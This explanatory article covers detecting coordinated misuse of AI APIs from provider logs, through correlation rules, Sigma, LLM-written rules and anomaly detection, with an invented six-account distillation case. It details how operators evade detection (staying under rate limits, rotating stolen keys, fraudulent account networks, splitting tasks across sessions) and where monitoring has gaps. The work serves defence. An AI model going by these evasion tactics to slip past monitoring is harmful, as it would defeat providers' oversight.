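# Detecting coordinated misuse of AI systems from logs: rules and anomaly detection

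## The logs, the misuse and the terms

Companies that run AI models for other people keep logs that record who called the model, when, and how much text went in and came out. Security staff search these logs for misuse, meaning use that the provider prohibits, such as breaking into someone's network or copying the model's answers in bulk to train a rival. Some misuse fits into one request, and a filter that reads the request can stop it. Coordinated misuse involves several steps, sessions or accounts that serve one purpose, and it is harder to detect because each piece may look like ordinary work.

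Defenders can look for coordinated misuse in three broad ways. They can write rules that join events from several logs, model normal use statistically and investigate departures from it, or keep a running record across sessions of what each user has obtained from the model. With any of these methods, they can use only what the system recorded and only the logs they have the right to read.

### What a deployed system records

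A customer's software sends requests to a model through an API (application programming interface) and identifies itself with an API key, a long secret string that works like a password. *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes request logging on Bedrock, its service for running models from several developers. Logging is off by default. Once the customer turns it on, each entry records the time, the customer's AWS account number, the region, a request ID, the model's name, the caller's identity and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the request and the answer. An entry can also include the full text of both.

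Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the documentation of OpenAI, Google, AWS and Anthropic and found that all four meter tokens for each request and can trace requests to an authenticated customer, though in varying depth.

Account events record what people do to the account itself, such as signing up, logging in, paying, creating a key or adding a colleague. OpenAI's *Audit Logs* lists 51 types of event that a customer organisation can retrieve, including successful and failed logins, new and deleted keys, added users and changed rate limits (caps on how much a customer may send in a given time). One type covers changes to the organisation's settings, including whether it logs its API calls, so an intruder who turned that logging off would leave a trace in the audit log. Entries for actions in a logged-in session can give the person's email address and network address, while entries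 for actions through an API key have a tracking ID for the key and no field for a network address. None of the 51 types covers payments, and card details are in the developer's billing records, which customers and outside researchers do not see.

A third kind of entry comes from tool calls. A tool call is an action that the model requests from other software, such as fetching a page or running code. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for software monitoring data, has drafted a format for these entries in *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. It has fields for the tool's name and type, an ID for the call, the arguments (what the model passed to the tool) and the result (what came back). The arguments, the result and the text of prompts and answers are opt-in because they may contain sensitive data. A log kept on the default settings would show that a model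 fetched a page, but not which page. Losing the arguments is a serious problem for misuse detection, because honest and dishonest users use the same tools and the arguments are often what tells them apart.

Some products in which the model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own, export all of this together. Niemi, in a research article for the software company Elastic, lists five event types that Anthropic's agents Claude Code and Cowork emit: the user's prompt, the request to the model, the decision to approve a tool, the tool's result, and errors. Every event includes the user's email address, an organisation ID, a session ID and a prompt ID. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can also produce traces that link each prompt to the requests and tool runs it set off. This is close to what an investigator would want, but tracing is a beta feature and is also off by default.

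### Why the logs are hard to join

The three kinds of log use different identifiers, which makes it hard for an investigator to tell whether one person is behind a set of requests. A Bedrock entry identifies the caller by a role and a session or user name inside AWS. An OpenAI audit entry has a user ID, an email address or a key's tracking ID. A tool entry in the OpenTelemetry format has a call ID, and the model-call entry beside it has a conversation ID only if the software had one available. Even for Bedrock alone, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution* (2026) describes ways to attribute a customer's usage by caller identity, project, workspace or tags on each request. The tags may be unreliable because they are the only field in a Bedrock entry that the caller supplies, and a thief with a working key can fill them in as he likes or leave them out.

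To trace a request to a person, the investigator also needs a table that maps keys to accounts and another that maps accounts to cards and sign-up addresses. If either table is missing or out of date, the trace fails.

Timestamps cause a smaller difficulty. AWS writes times in ISO 8601 format, while OpenAI's audit log uses Unix time, which counts seconds since the start of 1970, but converting between the two is easy. Combining records from different machines is harder. A customer's own server often runs the tools and timestamps the entries with its own clock. If that clock is a minute slow, the log will show a tool running before the model called it, and a detector that relies on the order of events will miss the sequence.

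The logs also differ in detail. One may hold full text and another only counts, and two logs can show different totals for the same request because they treat cached tokens (text the provider has already processed and stored) differently. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software should include these tokens in the input total, whereas Anthropic, according to Ansari, reports them in separate fields. Logs can also miss requests. Bedrock's request log captures calls through one of Bedrock's entry points but currently not those through another, called bedrock-mantle. Google logs requests to other developers' models only when they go through a regional address. An empty log may therefore mean either that nobody used the model or that the requests took a route the log doesn't cover.

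### Who holds which log

The developer that trained the model, the cloud host that runs it, and the company that uses it in its own product may each hold part of the record.

A developer that sells access directly is best placed to detect coordinated misuse because it can see requests, accounts and payments across all its customers. It loses most of that view when customers use its model through a cloud host. AWS says that the developer of a model on Bedrock has no access to the logs or to customers' prompts and answers. AWS runs classifiers (programs that sort text by type of harm) over the traffic and reserves the right to compile the resulting metrics and share them with the developer. A developer could use these metrics to notice possible misuse, but they would give it far less evidence than the text itself.

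These arrangements changed within a single year. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (June 2026) reported that customers using two Claude models now had to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, where people could review them. AWS's *Data retention* has since marked this data-sharing mode as legacy. It also describes a mode in which AWS's own staff review the data, which some developers require as a condition of offering their models on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, when AWS keeps a model's inputs and outputs for abuse detection, it stores and processes them itself and does not share them with the model's developer.

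The company that uses the model holds whatever records it has chosen to keep. On Bedrock, the request log goes into the customer's own storage. Ansari notes that Google writes the logs for other developers' models to a table that the customer owns. Often only the company using the model can see tool calls, because its application code runs the tools. It also knows things that nobody else does, such as which staff are on holiday and whether a new project explains a jump in traffic.

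An operation that uses several routes at once leaves part of its trail with each party. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that use large networks of fraudulent accounts to spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and third-party cloud platforms.

### Three forms of coordinated misuse

Coordinated misuse takes at least three forms, which differ in what the logs show and in who is well placed to notice.

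In one form of coordinated misuse, a single user works over many sessions. The user may split a prohibited task into requests that each look harmless (decomposition), or may need weeks to finish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes an espionage group in China that saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that each new session could continue where the last had stopped. The group had several operators, so it is not a pure example of this form, but it poses the same difficulty, because a detector that starts afresh with every session can analyze only part of the campaign at a time.

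In another form of coordinated misuse, one operator runs many accounts. The best-documented kind is bulk copying through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is normal when the stronger model's owner consents, but Anthropic prohibits it without consent. The same collection describes a campaign, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, that peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. A typical prompt in such campaigns asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. Anthropic explained in February 2026 that a prompt like this seems benign on its own, and that the sign of misuse is its repetition across accounts. In the part of the traffic that it attributed to another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, Anthropic found identical patterns, shared payment methods and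 coordinated timing.

The remaining form is the stolen key. The account is genuine and has a history, and its owner pays the bills. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who scanned publicly available software packages for exposed keys, then rotated his requests among them so that they blended with the owners' traffic. His campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. In a separate case, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checks at sign-up don't help here, and shared payment details would lead an investigator to the victim. That leaves a change in how the key is used, which the owner may be better able than the developer to recognise.

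Operators combine these forms. Resellers stock their networks with both fake accounts and stolen keys, and a patient operator with many accounts will also use many sessions. The cases come from Anthropic's own reports, and Anthropic says it chose them because they were notable. They show that each form occurs, but not how common it is. The attributions to named companies rest on evidence that Anthropic has published only in part.

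### Six accounts on an invented platform

A small case makes the definitions easier to fix. The platform, the accounts and the log lines below are all invented.

The platform has 10,000 accounts and limits each to 1,000 requests a day. The median account sends 40. One operator wants to copy the model's outputs in bulk and opens six accounts, A1 to A6, within 48 hours. Each then sends 900 requests a day to stay under the limit, for a combined total of 5,400. A1 and A2 use the same payment card. A2, A3, A4 and A5 connect from the same network range, a block of neighbouring internet addresses. A6 shares neither the card nor the range with the others.

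```
ACCOUNT LOG (Unix seconds)
1772442847  account.created  account=A1  card=C58  ip=192.0.2.17
1772443102  key.created      account=A1  key=K310
1772487600  account.created  account=A2  card=C58  ip=203.0.113.24
1772610730  account.created  account=A6  card=C91  ip=198.51.100.8

REQUEST LOG (ISO 8601, UTC)
2026-03-09T10:00:02Z  key=K310  model=large  tokens_in=412  tokens_out=2890
2026-03-09T10:00:03Z  key=K322  model=large  tokens_in=409  tokens_out=2914
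2026-03-09T10:00:03Z  key=K377  model=large  tokens_in=415  tokens_out=2871

TOOL LOG (ISO 8601, UTC)
2026-03-09T10:01:20Z  session=90ab  tool=run_code  arguments=-  result=-
```

None of these log lines is unusual by itself. The three requests are nearly the same size and arrive within about a second of one another, but the request log records only keys, and the excerpt links only K310 to an account. An analyst would need two more lines from the account log to learn that K322 belongs to A2 and K377 to A6. The tool entry can't yet be linked to the other logs because its session ID appears in neither of them and its arguments are missing.

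The volumes are realistic. At its peak, the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 a day per account. But an honest customer could produce much the same logs. A small firm might open accounts for six employees in one week, pay for two of the accounts with the same company card, and run a large batch of documents through the model every night.

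### Terms for detection and its errors

Any detector has to group events by an entity, such as an account, an API key, a payment card or a network address. The choice matters in the example, where grouping by account makes the operator look like six customers, each under the limit, while grouping by card merges two of the six into one.

A rule is a human-written condition that raises an alert when log events meet it. "Two accounts opened within 48 hours on the same card" is a rule, and it would catch A1 and A2. Such rules depend on event correlation, which means joining events from different logs by entity, time or order so that the detector can evaluate them together. Anomaly detection scores behaviour by how far it departs from a statistical model of what is normal, so it doesn't need a written description of the misuse. The baseline is the record of past or typical behaviour used for the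 comparison. A count of 900 requests in a day is more than twenty times a median of 40, but whether it is rare depends on how many heavy users the platform has. A stateful monitor keeps information about an entity from one session to the next, such as a running total of what an account has extracted on one subject.

All of these make mistakes, and there are standard names for them. Suppose a detector flags every account in the network range that A2 to A5 use, and that one harmless customer happens to sit in the same range. It flags five accounts:

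| | Misuse | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 (hits) | 1 (false alarm) |
| Not flagged | 2 (misses) | 9,993 (correctly left alone) |

Recall is the share of real misuse that the detector flags, here 4 of 6, or 67 percent. Precision is the share of alerts that are real misuse, 4 of 5, or 80 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, 1 of 9,994, or about 0.01 percent. People often confuse the last two because both concern false alarms, but precision is calculated by dividing by the number of alerts, and the false-positive rate by dividing by the number of harmless cases, which is usually very large.

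The figures also depend on whether one counts accounts or operations. This detector missed a third of the accounts but still detected the only operation, since it found the other four accounts. A competent analyst might then find A1 through the shared card, but would need some other clue to find A6.

The base rate is the share of all users, sessions or events that involve misuse. In the example it is 6 accounts in 10,000, or 0.06 percent. At that base rate, even a 1 percent false-positive rate would produce about 100 false alarms, far more than the six real cases.

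## The case for written rules that join events across logs

When only six accounts in 10,000 belong to a dishonest operator, a detector that relies on one weak sign will mostly flag honest customers. People who write detection rules try to avoid this by requiring several signs at once. Many customers share a payment card with a colleague, and many new accounts are busy, but groups of busy new accounts that share a card are much rarer. Supporters of rules also like them because each alert comes with a reason that a colleague or a banned customer can check against the logs.

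### From log lines to an alert

Security teams usually run their rules on a SIEM (security information and event management system), software that collects logs from many sources. The SIEM first converts each log to common fields. On the invented platform, that means converting Unix seconds to UTC times and using the same field name for the account everywhere. Small mistakes in this step can delay detection. Google Cloud's *Understand rule detection delays*, a manual page for Google's SIEM, gives the example of an event that happens at 10:00 US Eastern Time and arrives five minutes later with no time zone. The system assumes UTC and treats the event as five hours late, so the rule doesn't include it until a later run.

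The SIEM then works out which identifiers belong to the same person, machine or account, a step called entity resolution, or aliasing in Google's terminology. A network may give a laptop a different address each day, so an entry that shows only 10.0.0.5 is of little use until another log shows which machine had that address. In Google's example, the entry arrives at 1:00 pm, the record that identifies the machine arrives at 2:30 pm, and the system then adds the machine's name to the earlier entry. On an AI platform, the same step would attach account A2 to every request made with key K322.

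The software next tests single events against conditions such as "someone created an account" or "this request used the large model". These tests use few resources because the software can discard each event after testing it. *Module correlation_engine*, the documentation for a software library that runs correlation rules, describes this part as stateless. The matches then go to a part that stores information about earlier events, which it needs for counting and ordering.

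The software could count each account's daily requests with one counter per account, reset at midnight. This takes almost no memory, but it splits a burst of requests that starts at 11 pm and continues past midnight. A moving 24-hour window avoids the split, but the software may then have to store the time of every matching event for a day. With 10,000 accounts and a limit of 1,000 requests each, that is at most 10 million timestamps, or about 80 megabytes at eight bytes each. One such rule is easy to run, but hundreds of them with windows of several weeks would be much harder to run.

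Some rules also depend on the order of events. EQL's *Implementation Details*, part of the manual for Event Query Language, explains how software can test order without comparing every event with every other. In its example, a rule matches when a user runs whoami, hostname and ifconfig in that order, as an intruder might do to learn about a machine he has just entered. For each user, the software keeps at most one unfinished sequence at each stage. The user "root" runs whoami twice, as events 1 and 2, and the software keeps only event 2. Root then runs hostname (event 4), which moves the sequence to the second stage. Running hostname again (event 5) has no effect, because no sequence is left at the first stage. Another whoami (event 7) starts a new sequence, and then ifconfig (event 9) completes the old one, giving a match that contains events 2, 4 and 9.

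This method saves memory because the number of unfinished sequences depends on the number of users and stages, not on how many ways the events could pair up. But the match leaves out events 1 and 5, so an analyst who wants to see all the events has to return to the full log.

Sequence rules can still run out of memory. In *Security Detection Rules Cause*, a post on Elastic's user forum about an older version of its software, a user collecting logs from about 265 Windows machines reported that several sequence rules kept failing at a 3-gigabyte memory limit. Rule writers can reduce the load by giving a sequence a time limit or, as Elastic's *EQL search* describes, by naming an event that ends the wait for the rest of the sequence.

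Joining events from different logs works in much the same way, if the logs share a value. *Correlation Rules (Beta)*, a manual page from the security software company Panther, describes rules that detect a group of events in any order, or in a set sequence, across several types of log within a period of time. On the invented platform, a rule about cards and request volumes would have to join the two through the table that maps keys to accounts.

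The last step is to merge related alerts into one case. Otherwise, five linked accounts could produce five alerts, which might go to five analysts. In Google's system, a rule can take earlier detections as input and produce one composite alert. A weak sign can then stay at low severity until it appears with others.

### Late and missing entries

A rule that runs on a schedule can miss an entry that arrives late. Microsoft's *Handle ingestion delay in scheduled analytics rules* gives an example from Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM. A rule runs every five minutes and checks events from the past five minutes. An event happens just before one run but takes two minutes to arrive. That run misses the event because it hasn't arrived yet, and the next run misses it because it is then more than five minutes old. Extending the period to seven minutes solves this, but the periods then overlap and some events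 raise two alerts. Microsoft's rule therefore selects events that occurred in the past seven minutes and arrived in the past five, so that each event counts in only one run.

Delays cause more problems for rules that join events, because one late entry is enough to prevent a match. In an example from Google Cloud, a rule looks for two events within 30 minutes of each other. They happen at 9:03 and 9:05, but the record of the 9:03 event doesn't arrive until 10:05, after the system has checked that half-hour. The system checks again about four hours after the original run and raises the alert at around 2 pm. A five-hour delay hardly matters when a campaign to copy a model lasts for weeks, but it could matter a great deal when someone is using a stolen key to break into a network.

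A log that never arrives is a worse problem. A rule that needs it will not fire, and nobody can tell this apart from a day with nothing to detect. Rules that look for a missing event have the opposite problem and fire when they shouldn't. For example, if the account log stopped, a rule that flags any key with no record of its creation would flag every new customer. Google's system waits at least an hour before it evaluates such rules, which helps if a log is late but not if it is lost. Defenders also need a separate check that each log is still arriving.

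### A rule for the six accounts

The operator on the invented platform opened accounts A1 to A6 within 48 hours and sends 900 requests a day from each. A1 and A2 share a card, A2 to A5 share a network range, and A6 shares neither. A rule for this case might look like this:

```
LINK two accounts if they share a payment card
                  OR a network range

GROUP = an account plus every account linked to it,
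        directly or through other accounts

ALERT if a group contains 3 or more accounts that
      all opened within 48 hours of one another
      AND each sent 500 or more requests on the same day

SHOW the accounts, the card or range behind each link,
     the opening times and the request counts
```

The rule catches A1 to A5. A1 joins the group only through A2, which has both the card and the range. The rule misses A6, which is just as new and busy, so recall is five out of six, or 83 percent.

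The effect of changing a condition depends on which honest customers are using the service. Suppose a small firm opened four accounts, F1 to F4, in one morning from its office network, and each account sends about 60 requests a day. Suppose also that three developers who have never met, D1 to D3, signed up during the same 48 hours as the operator, and each runs a job that sends 600 requests a day.

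| Version of the rule | Operator's accounts flagged | Harmless accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| As written | A1–A5 | none |
| Links by network range only | A2–A5 | none |
| Links by card only | none | none |
| 50 requests a day instead of 500 | A1–A5 | F1–F4 |
| No link needed | A1–A6 | D1–D3 |

Linking accounts by card alone finds nothing because it connects only A1 and A2, and the rule requires three accounts. Removing the link requirement finds all six accounts but also flags three unrelated ones, and a platform with more sign-ups would have many more of these false positives. A missing log entry can weaken detection as much as a bad condition. Without A2's entry in the account log, nothing connects A1 to the others, and the rule reports only A3, A4 and A5.

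Even the original version would flag the firm if it ran a nightly batch of 900 requests from each of its four accounts, because it would then meet every condition. A higher request limit wouldn't help, since the operator's accounts also send 900. Requiring five linked accounts instead of three would avoid flagging this firm, but not an equally busy firm with five accounts. The rule's author would have to exempt companies whose identity the platform has verified, or have someone read a sample of the requests before acting. The example also makes the rule look more effective than it is, because whoever set the limit at 500 already knew that this operator sends 900.

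### Sigma, a shared format

Each SIEM has its own query language, so a rule written for one won't run on another. Sigma is an open format that lets an author write a rule once, in a structured text file, and convert it for different SIEMs. SigmaHQ, the project that maintains Sigma, offers more than 3,000 free rules, which professional detection engineers review. Panther's *Your Guide to the Sigma Rules Open Standard for Threat Detection* explains that a backend translates a Sigma rule into the language of one SIEM, and a processing pipeline adapts it to a particular log source.

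In early versions of Sigma, a rule could refer to only one log source, which made it hard to join events. SigmaHQ's *Sigma Correlation Rules Specification* (2024) replaced this approach with separate correlation rules that refer to ordinary rules by name, even when those rules cover different logs. An `event_count` rule counts matching events, while a `value_count` rule counts the different values in a field, such as the usernames one machine has tried. A `temporal` rule requires several kinds of event within a set time, and `temporal_ordered` also requires them to happen in order. Rule writers can chain these rules. In one of SigmaHQ's examples, the first rule detects ten or more failed logins by one user within ten minutes, and a second rule uses that result to detect a subsequent successful login by the same user.

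Part of the rule for the six accounts looks like this in Sigma:

```
title: Several new accounts from one network range
correlation:
    type: value_count
    rules:
        - account_created
    group-by:
        - network_range
    timespan: 2d
    condition:
        field: account
        gte: 3
```

This would flag A2 to A5 before they had sent any requests, but it would also flag the small firm. "Card or range" is harder to write because events must match on every field listed under `group-by`. The rule's author would need two rules, or the platform would first have to give linked accounts a common group number. If the logs use different names for the same thing, such as a source address in one and a destination address in another, the author can declare an alias that joins them.

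Converting a rule for a SIEM can change what the rule tests. SigmaHQ warns that some SIEMs can detect that two events happened close together but not which came first, so they may raise false alarms. Others work only in fixed blocks of time, so a one-hour rule would miss a pair of events at 9:55 and 10:05. Under the specification, the converter should warn the user about such limits.

Sigma has also made exemptions easier to manage. Graylog's *Sigma Specification 2.0* describes filters, which hold known harmless cases in one place and apply them to many rules. The invented platform could keep its list of verified companies in a filter and update it without changing the rules.

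### What published rules for AI logs test

The published rules for AI logs are mostly simpler than the example above, and their names can overstate what they detect. Elastic's *Potential Azure OpenAI Model Theft* (2025) covers OpenAI models that run on Microsoft's cloud. According to its description, it detects signs that someone is stealing or copying a model, such as odd access patterns or large data transfers. But the query examines only audit entries for ListKey, the operation that retrieves a resource's access keys. It groups these entries by resource (one customer's installation of the service) and raises an alert if a resource has 100 or more of them or if the longest response among them reaches a length of 1,000,000.

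The query discards other entries first, so the length test never applies to the model's answers. In practice, the rule tests whether a resource's keys are being retrieved unusually often. That could indicate key theft, but it is weak evidence that anyone is copying the model. The rule also doesn't group by caller, so it can't distinguish 100 programs that each fetch a key once from one thief who fetches it 100 times. Elastic lists authorised training and scheduled high-volume transfers among the likely false alarms.

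In *Part Two*, Smith-DaSilva presents several of Panther's rules with their code. One aims to detect abnormal token use on Bedrock, but it has no record of what is normal for the customer. It compares the total tokens in a single call with a fixed limit of a few thousand, which varies by model family. It also fires if a call uses many tokens and produces no output. The rule never adds calls together, so it detects long calls but not high volume, although Smith-DaSilva says it helps defenders spot bulk content generation. The invented operator's requests use about 3,300 tokens each, so whether the rule would fire on them depends only on which model family he uses.

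That rule also reads the token counts from the logged body of the answer and counts a missing body as zero tokens, so it will never fire for a customer who doesn't log answers. Defenders who install a published rule need to check details like this against their own logs.

Panther has a correlation rule for password guessing on OpenAI accounts. It fires when five or more failed logins come before a successful one for the same email address within 30 minutes. Its two test cases check that the rule fires when a user fails five times and then gets in, and that it doesn't fire when the successful login belongs to someone else. The rule could help a company notice that someone has taken over an employee's account, but it wouldn't help with stolen API keys, since a thief can use a key without logging in.

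SigmaHQ also lists Agent Threat Rules, a separate open format for threats to AI agents, whose rules can be exported to Sigma. These threats include prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the model will read. Most are attacks on an agent and its user rather than misuse by the user.

None of the rules from Elastic or Panther would connect the six accounts. Providers may keep much better rules private to avoid helping the people they are looking for, so the published rules are weak evidence of how well rules can work against coordinated misuse.

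### Reasons that people can check

*RulePilot* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that SIEM rules remain widespread because they take little computing power to run and are easy to explain. It notes that some neural-network detectors perform very well but use a lot of computing power and take a long time to detect an attack.

Clear explanations matter most when a provider wants to ban someone. Suppose the provider closes A1 to A5 and the operator appeals. The alert lists the card, the network range, the opening times and the request counts, and a reviewer can check each of these in the logs. If the customer turns out to be the small firm, the reviewer can see which condition was too broad and add an exemption. An anomaly score alone would give the reviewer much less information, although some statistical systems also report which measurements raised the score.

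A rule can also follow the provider's terms of service closely. Suppose the terms forbid customers from opening extra accounts to get around the request limit. If the provider has good evidence that one customer controls several accounts and that their combined requests exceed the limit, it has evidence of a breach. It doesn't have to show what the customer meant to do with the answers. But if the provider wants to ban the customer for distillation, the same alert is only a reason to look at the requests.

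Rules are easy to audit because they are short texts. A team can record who changed a rule and why, write test cases for it as Panther does, and run it over old logs to see whom it would have flagged. Rules also need no training data. A new platform has no history of normal use, and even an established provider may have only a few confirmed campaigns to learn from. An analyst who has read about one campaign can still write a rule the same day.

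Rules catch only what someone foresaw, as critics point out, but supporters reply that a rule's author has to foresee a kind of behaviour, not a particular attacker. SigmaHQ's generic rules, for example, describe a technique regardless of who uses it. This reply is fairly convincing for bulk copying, because an operator who wants millions of answers from a platform with a daily limit needs many accounts, and a rule's author can work that out before any campaign begins. Anthropic reported shared payment methods and coordinated timing in the traffic it attributed to DeepSeek, and a rule could test for both.

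The reply is less convincing for a user who splits one harmful project into ordinary questions over several weeks. Such a user needs neither extra accounts nor a high volume of requests. A rule writer would have to know in advance which harmless-looking questions add up to something dangerous, and there may be a great many combinations.

Rules also take a lot of work. Someone has to map the fields, learn how late each log usually arrives, set the limits and add exemptions as customers complain. Wang and colleagues, who worked with security companies in Singapore, say that writing rules is slow and depends on expert knowledge, and that rules need constant updates as attackers change their methods.

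### Having a language model write the rules

Wang and colleagues built RulePilot to reduce this work. An analyst describes an attack in plain English, and a language model writes a rule for Splunk, a widely used SIEM. RulePilot first works out what the rule should detect, which logs and fields it needs and how to combine them, and puts each step into a simpler intermediate form before producing the query. It then checks the syntax, runs the rule on logs in Splunk and revises it if the results don't fit the aim. The team chose Splunk's own language partly because they believed that Sigma couldn't count events or use time windows, but Sigma has been able to do both since its 2024 specification.

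The team downloaded 1,699 official Splunk rules, gave RulePilot their descriptions and compared its rules with the originals. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, RulePilot scored 43.4 out of 100 on BLEU, a common measure of overlap in wording, while GPT-4o alone scored 30.9. Similar wording doesn't mean that a rule works, so a further test is more informative. The team simulated attacks on a Windows 10 machine in 61 small tests, collected 229,968 log entries and ran the generated rules on them. The results varied widely with the attacker's aim:

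| Attacker's aim | RulePilot precision | RulePilot recall | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stealing passwords | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Exploring the system | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Sending data out | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Causing damage | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Gaining more privileges | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

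RulePilot did at least as well as GPT-4o alone on every measure except recall on attacks that cause damage. Its worst result was on attempts to gain more privileges, where its rules missed nearly four-fifths of the malicious entries. Wang and colleagues explain that the descriptions in these cases didn't specify the behaviour that would reveal the attack in the logs. This suggests that RulePilot helps much more with writing rules than with anticipating misuse, since someone still has to know what the misuse looks like.

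Joining events was also the hardest part in a test of converting rules from Microsoft's query language to Splunk's. The test used 30 rules from an industry partner: ten that count events, ten that list attributes, and ten that join several sources. The converted counting and listing rules retrieved exactly the right entries. The joining rules, which are the kind needed to detect coordinated misuse, scored 0.919 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. That is still a good score, but ten rules are very few.

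Another rule in the paper, generated by RulePilot, would never fire as printed. It is meant to detect someone who creates a login profile on AWS and then logs in from the same address within five minutes. Wang and colleagues present it as better than GPT-4o's version because it joins the two events in order. However, one line keeps only the rows in which the event name is both "CreateLoginProfile" and "ConsoleLogin", and no row can meet that condition. Wang and colleagues say that a person should check each rule before a company uses it.

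With GPT-4o, RulePilot took 78 seconds and about six cents per rule, so it could save an analyst time even with careful checking. The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may write better rules. The number of false alarms in practice is harder to estimate because the team tested the rules on logs from a controlled machine where they had staged the attacks themselves. A platform with thousands of customers would have far more harmless activity that happens to match the rules. The test also didn't include any logs from AI systems.

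## The case for statistical anomaly detection

Someone writing a detection rule has to know what misuse will look like in the logs. Anomaly detection instead needs a baseline of ordinary use, so it may catch misuse that nobody has thought of. It can also compare accounts and find groups whose members look innocent individually.

### Denning's model

The approach goes back to *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) by Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist then at the research institute SRI International. She proposed that people who break into a computer or abuse their access to it will use it abnormally, so software could find them by looking for abnormal patterns in the computer's audit records. For example, someone who logs in with a stolen password may do so at a different time or from a different place than the account's owner.

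In Denning's design, the software keeps statistical profiles of how subjects, such as users, act on objects, such as files and programs. A profile might cover the number of logins in a day or the processor time a program takes. As each new audit record arrives, the software updates the profile and reports an anomaly if the new value is too far from the old ones. The design doesn't depend on the type of computer or the weakness an intruder exploits. It fits AI logs with few changes, with accounts or API keys as the subjects and models and tools as the objects.

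Denning described several ways to decide how far from normal is too far. One is a fixed limit, which is hard to tell apart from a rule. Others use the average and spread of past values, combine several measures, or estimate how likely one event is to follow another. Most of today's methods are more elaborate versions of these.

### A baseline for each account

Suppose a small firm on the invented platform has sent an average of 40 requests a day for two months, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far values typically lie from their average) of 10. A thief copies its key and sends another 200 requests a day. The new total of about 240 is 20 standard deviations above the firm's average. A rule that fires at 500 requests would miss this, and the platform's cap of 1,000 wouldn't stop it. A baseline for each account is therefore a good way to look for stolen keys, because it compares the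 account's usage with its own history.

Deciding how large a departure should raise an alert is harder. Denning used Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most 1/d² of the values in any distribution lie more than d standard deviations from the average. With d = 4, that is at most 6.25 percent, but if the values follow a bell curve, it is only about 0.006 percent. A platform that checks 10,000 honest accounts every day could therefore get as many as 625 false alarms a day in the first case, and would expect fewer than one in the second. Customers' usage is often far from a bell curve, since a firm may send almost nothing for a week and then process a year's invoices in one night.

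A finer baseline can allow for such habits, but it takes longer to build. If the software keeps a separate average for each of the 168 hours in a week, two months of logs give it only eight or nine observations for each hour.

This method does little against the operator with six accounts. A1 to A6 have no history, so if the platform spends two weeks learning what is normal for them, it will treat their 900 requests a day as normal. The platform could compare them with other new accounts instead. They would then stand out, but so would every honest customer who started with a large job. An operator who imitated ordinary customers would be even harder to notice.

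### Outliers over many measures

An account can be unusual in its combination of measures even if each one is common. Suppose 200 honest accounts are as busy as A1, and many quieter accounts send prompts of nearly constant length, but hardly any account besides A1 combines the two. An analyst who looked at volume and prompt length separately would see nothing odd about A1.

*Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) introduced a popular method for finding such cases. The software first describes each account by numbers called features, such as its daily requests, average prompt length, variation in prompt length and number of active hours. It then draws a random sample, typically of 256 accounts. It picks a random feature and a random value between that feature's lowest and highest values in the sample, then divides the accounts into those below the value and those above it. It keeps dividing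 each group in the same way until every account is alone.

The number of divisions needed to isolate an account x is its path length, h(x). An account in the middle of a crowd takes many divisions, while one that differs from the rest tends to end up alone after a few. A single series of random divisions (a tree) depends heavily on luck, so the software builds perhaps 100 trees from different samples and averages the path lengths. It then turns the average, E[h(x)], into a score:

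```
score(x) = 2^( -E[h(x)] / c(n) )

c(n) = 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(n-1)) - 2(n-1)/n
```

Here n is the number of accounts in each sample, and c(n) is the expected average path length in a random tree of that size. For n = 256, c(n) is about 10.25. An account with an average path of 5 scores 2^(-5/10.25), or about 0.71, and one with an average path of 10.25 scores 0.5. The score approaches 1 as the path gets shorter.

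A score of 0.71 means that the account is easier to separate from the others than most are, not that there is a 71 percent chance of misuse. If analysts investigate the top 1 percent every day, they will investigate 100 accounts even on a day with no misuse. They also can't tell from the score which features made an account stand out, so they need to use another tool or inspect the account themselves.

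Small samples help detect accounts that behave alike. In the full data, each of six near-identical accounts would have five close neighbours, which could make it look normal. But a tree that includes one of them, A1, in its sample of 256 has only about a 12 percent chance of including any of the other five, so A1 usually looks isolated. Sampling doesn't help against a very large campaign. If one operator ran a third of all accounts, an average sample would contain about 85 of them, and their behaviour would look normal.

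### Unexpected events in a sequence

The order of events can also be unusual. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses a neural network to detect this. The software converts each log line into an event type and trains the network on logs from normal operation. The network then ranks the event types that could come next, based on the last several events. If the actual event isn't among the most likely candidates, the software flags it. It accepts several candidates because a program working normally may have several reasonable next steps. A separate part of the system checks for unusual values inside the log lines.

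The same idea suits AI agents because their tool calls form a sequence. A coding agent might usually read a file, change it and run the tests. If it changes a file and then scans another company's network, a model of its usual sequences would rank the scan as a very unlikely next call.

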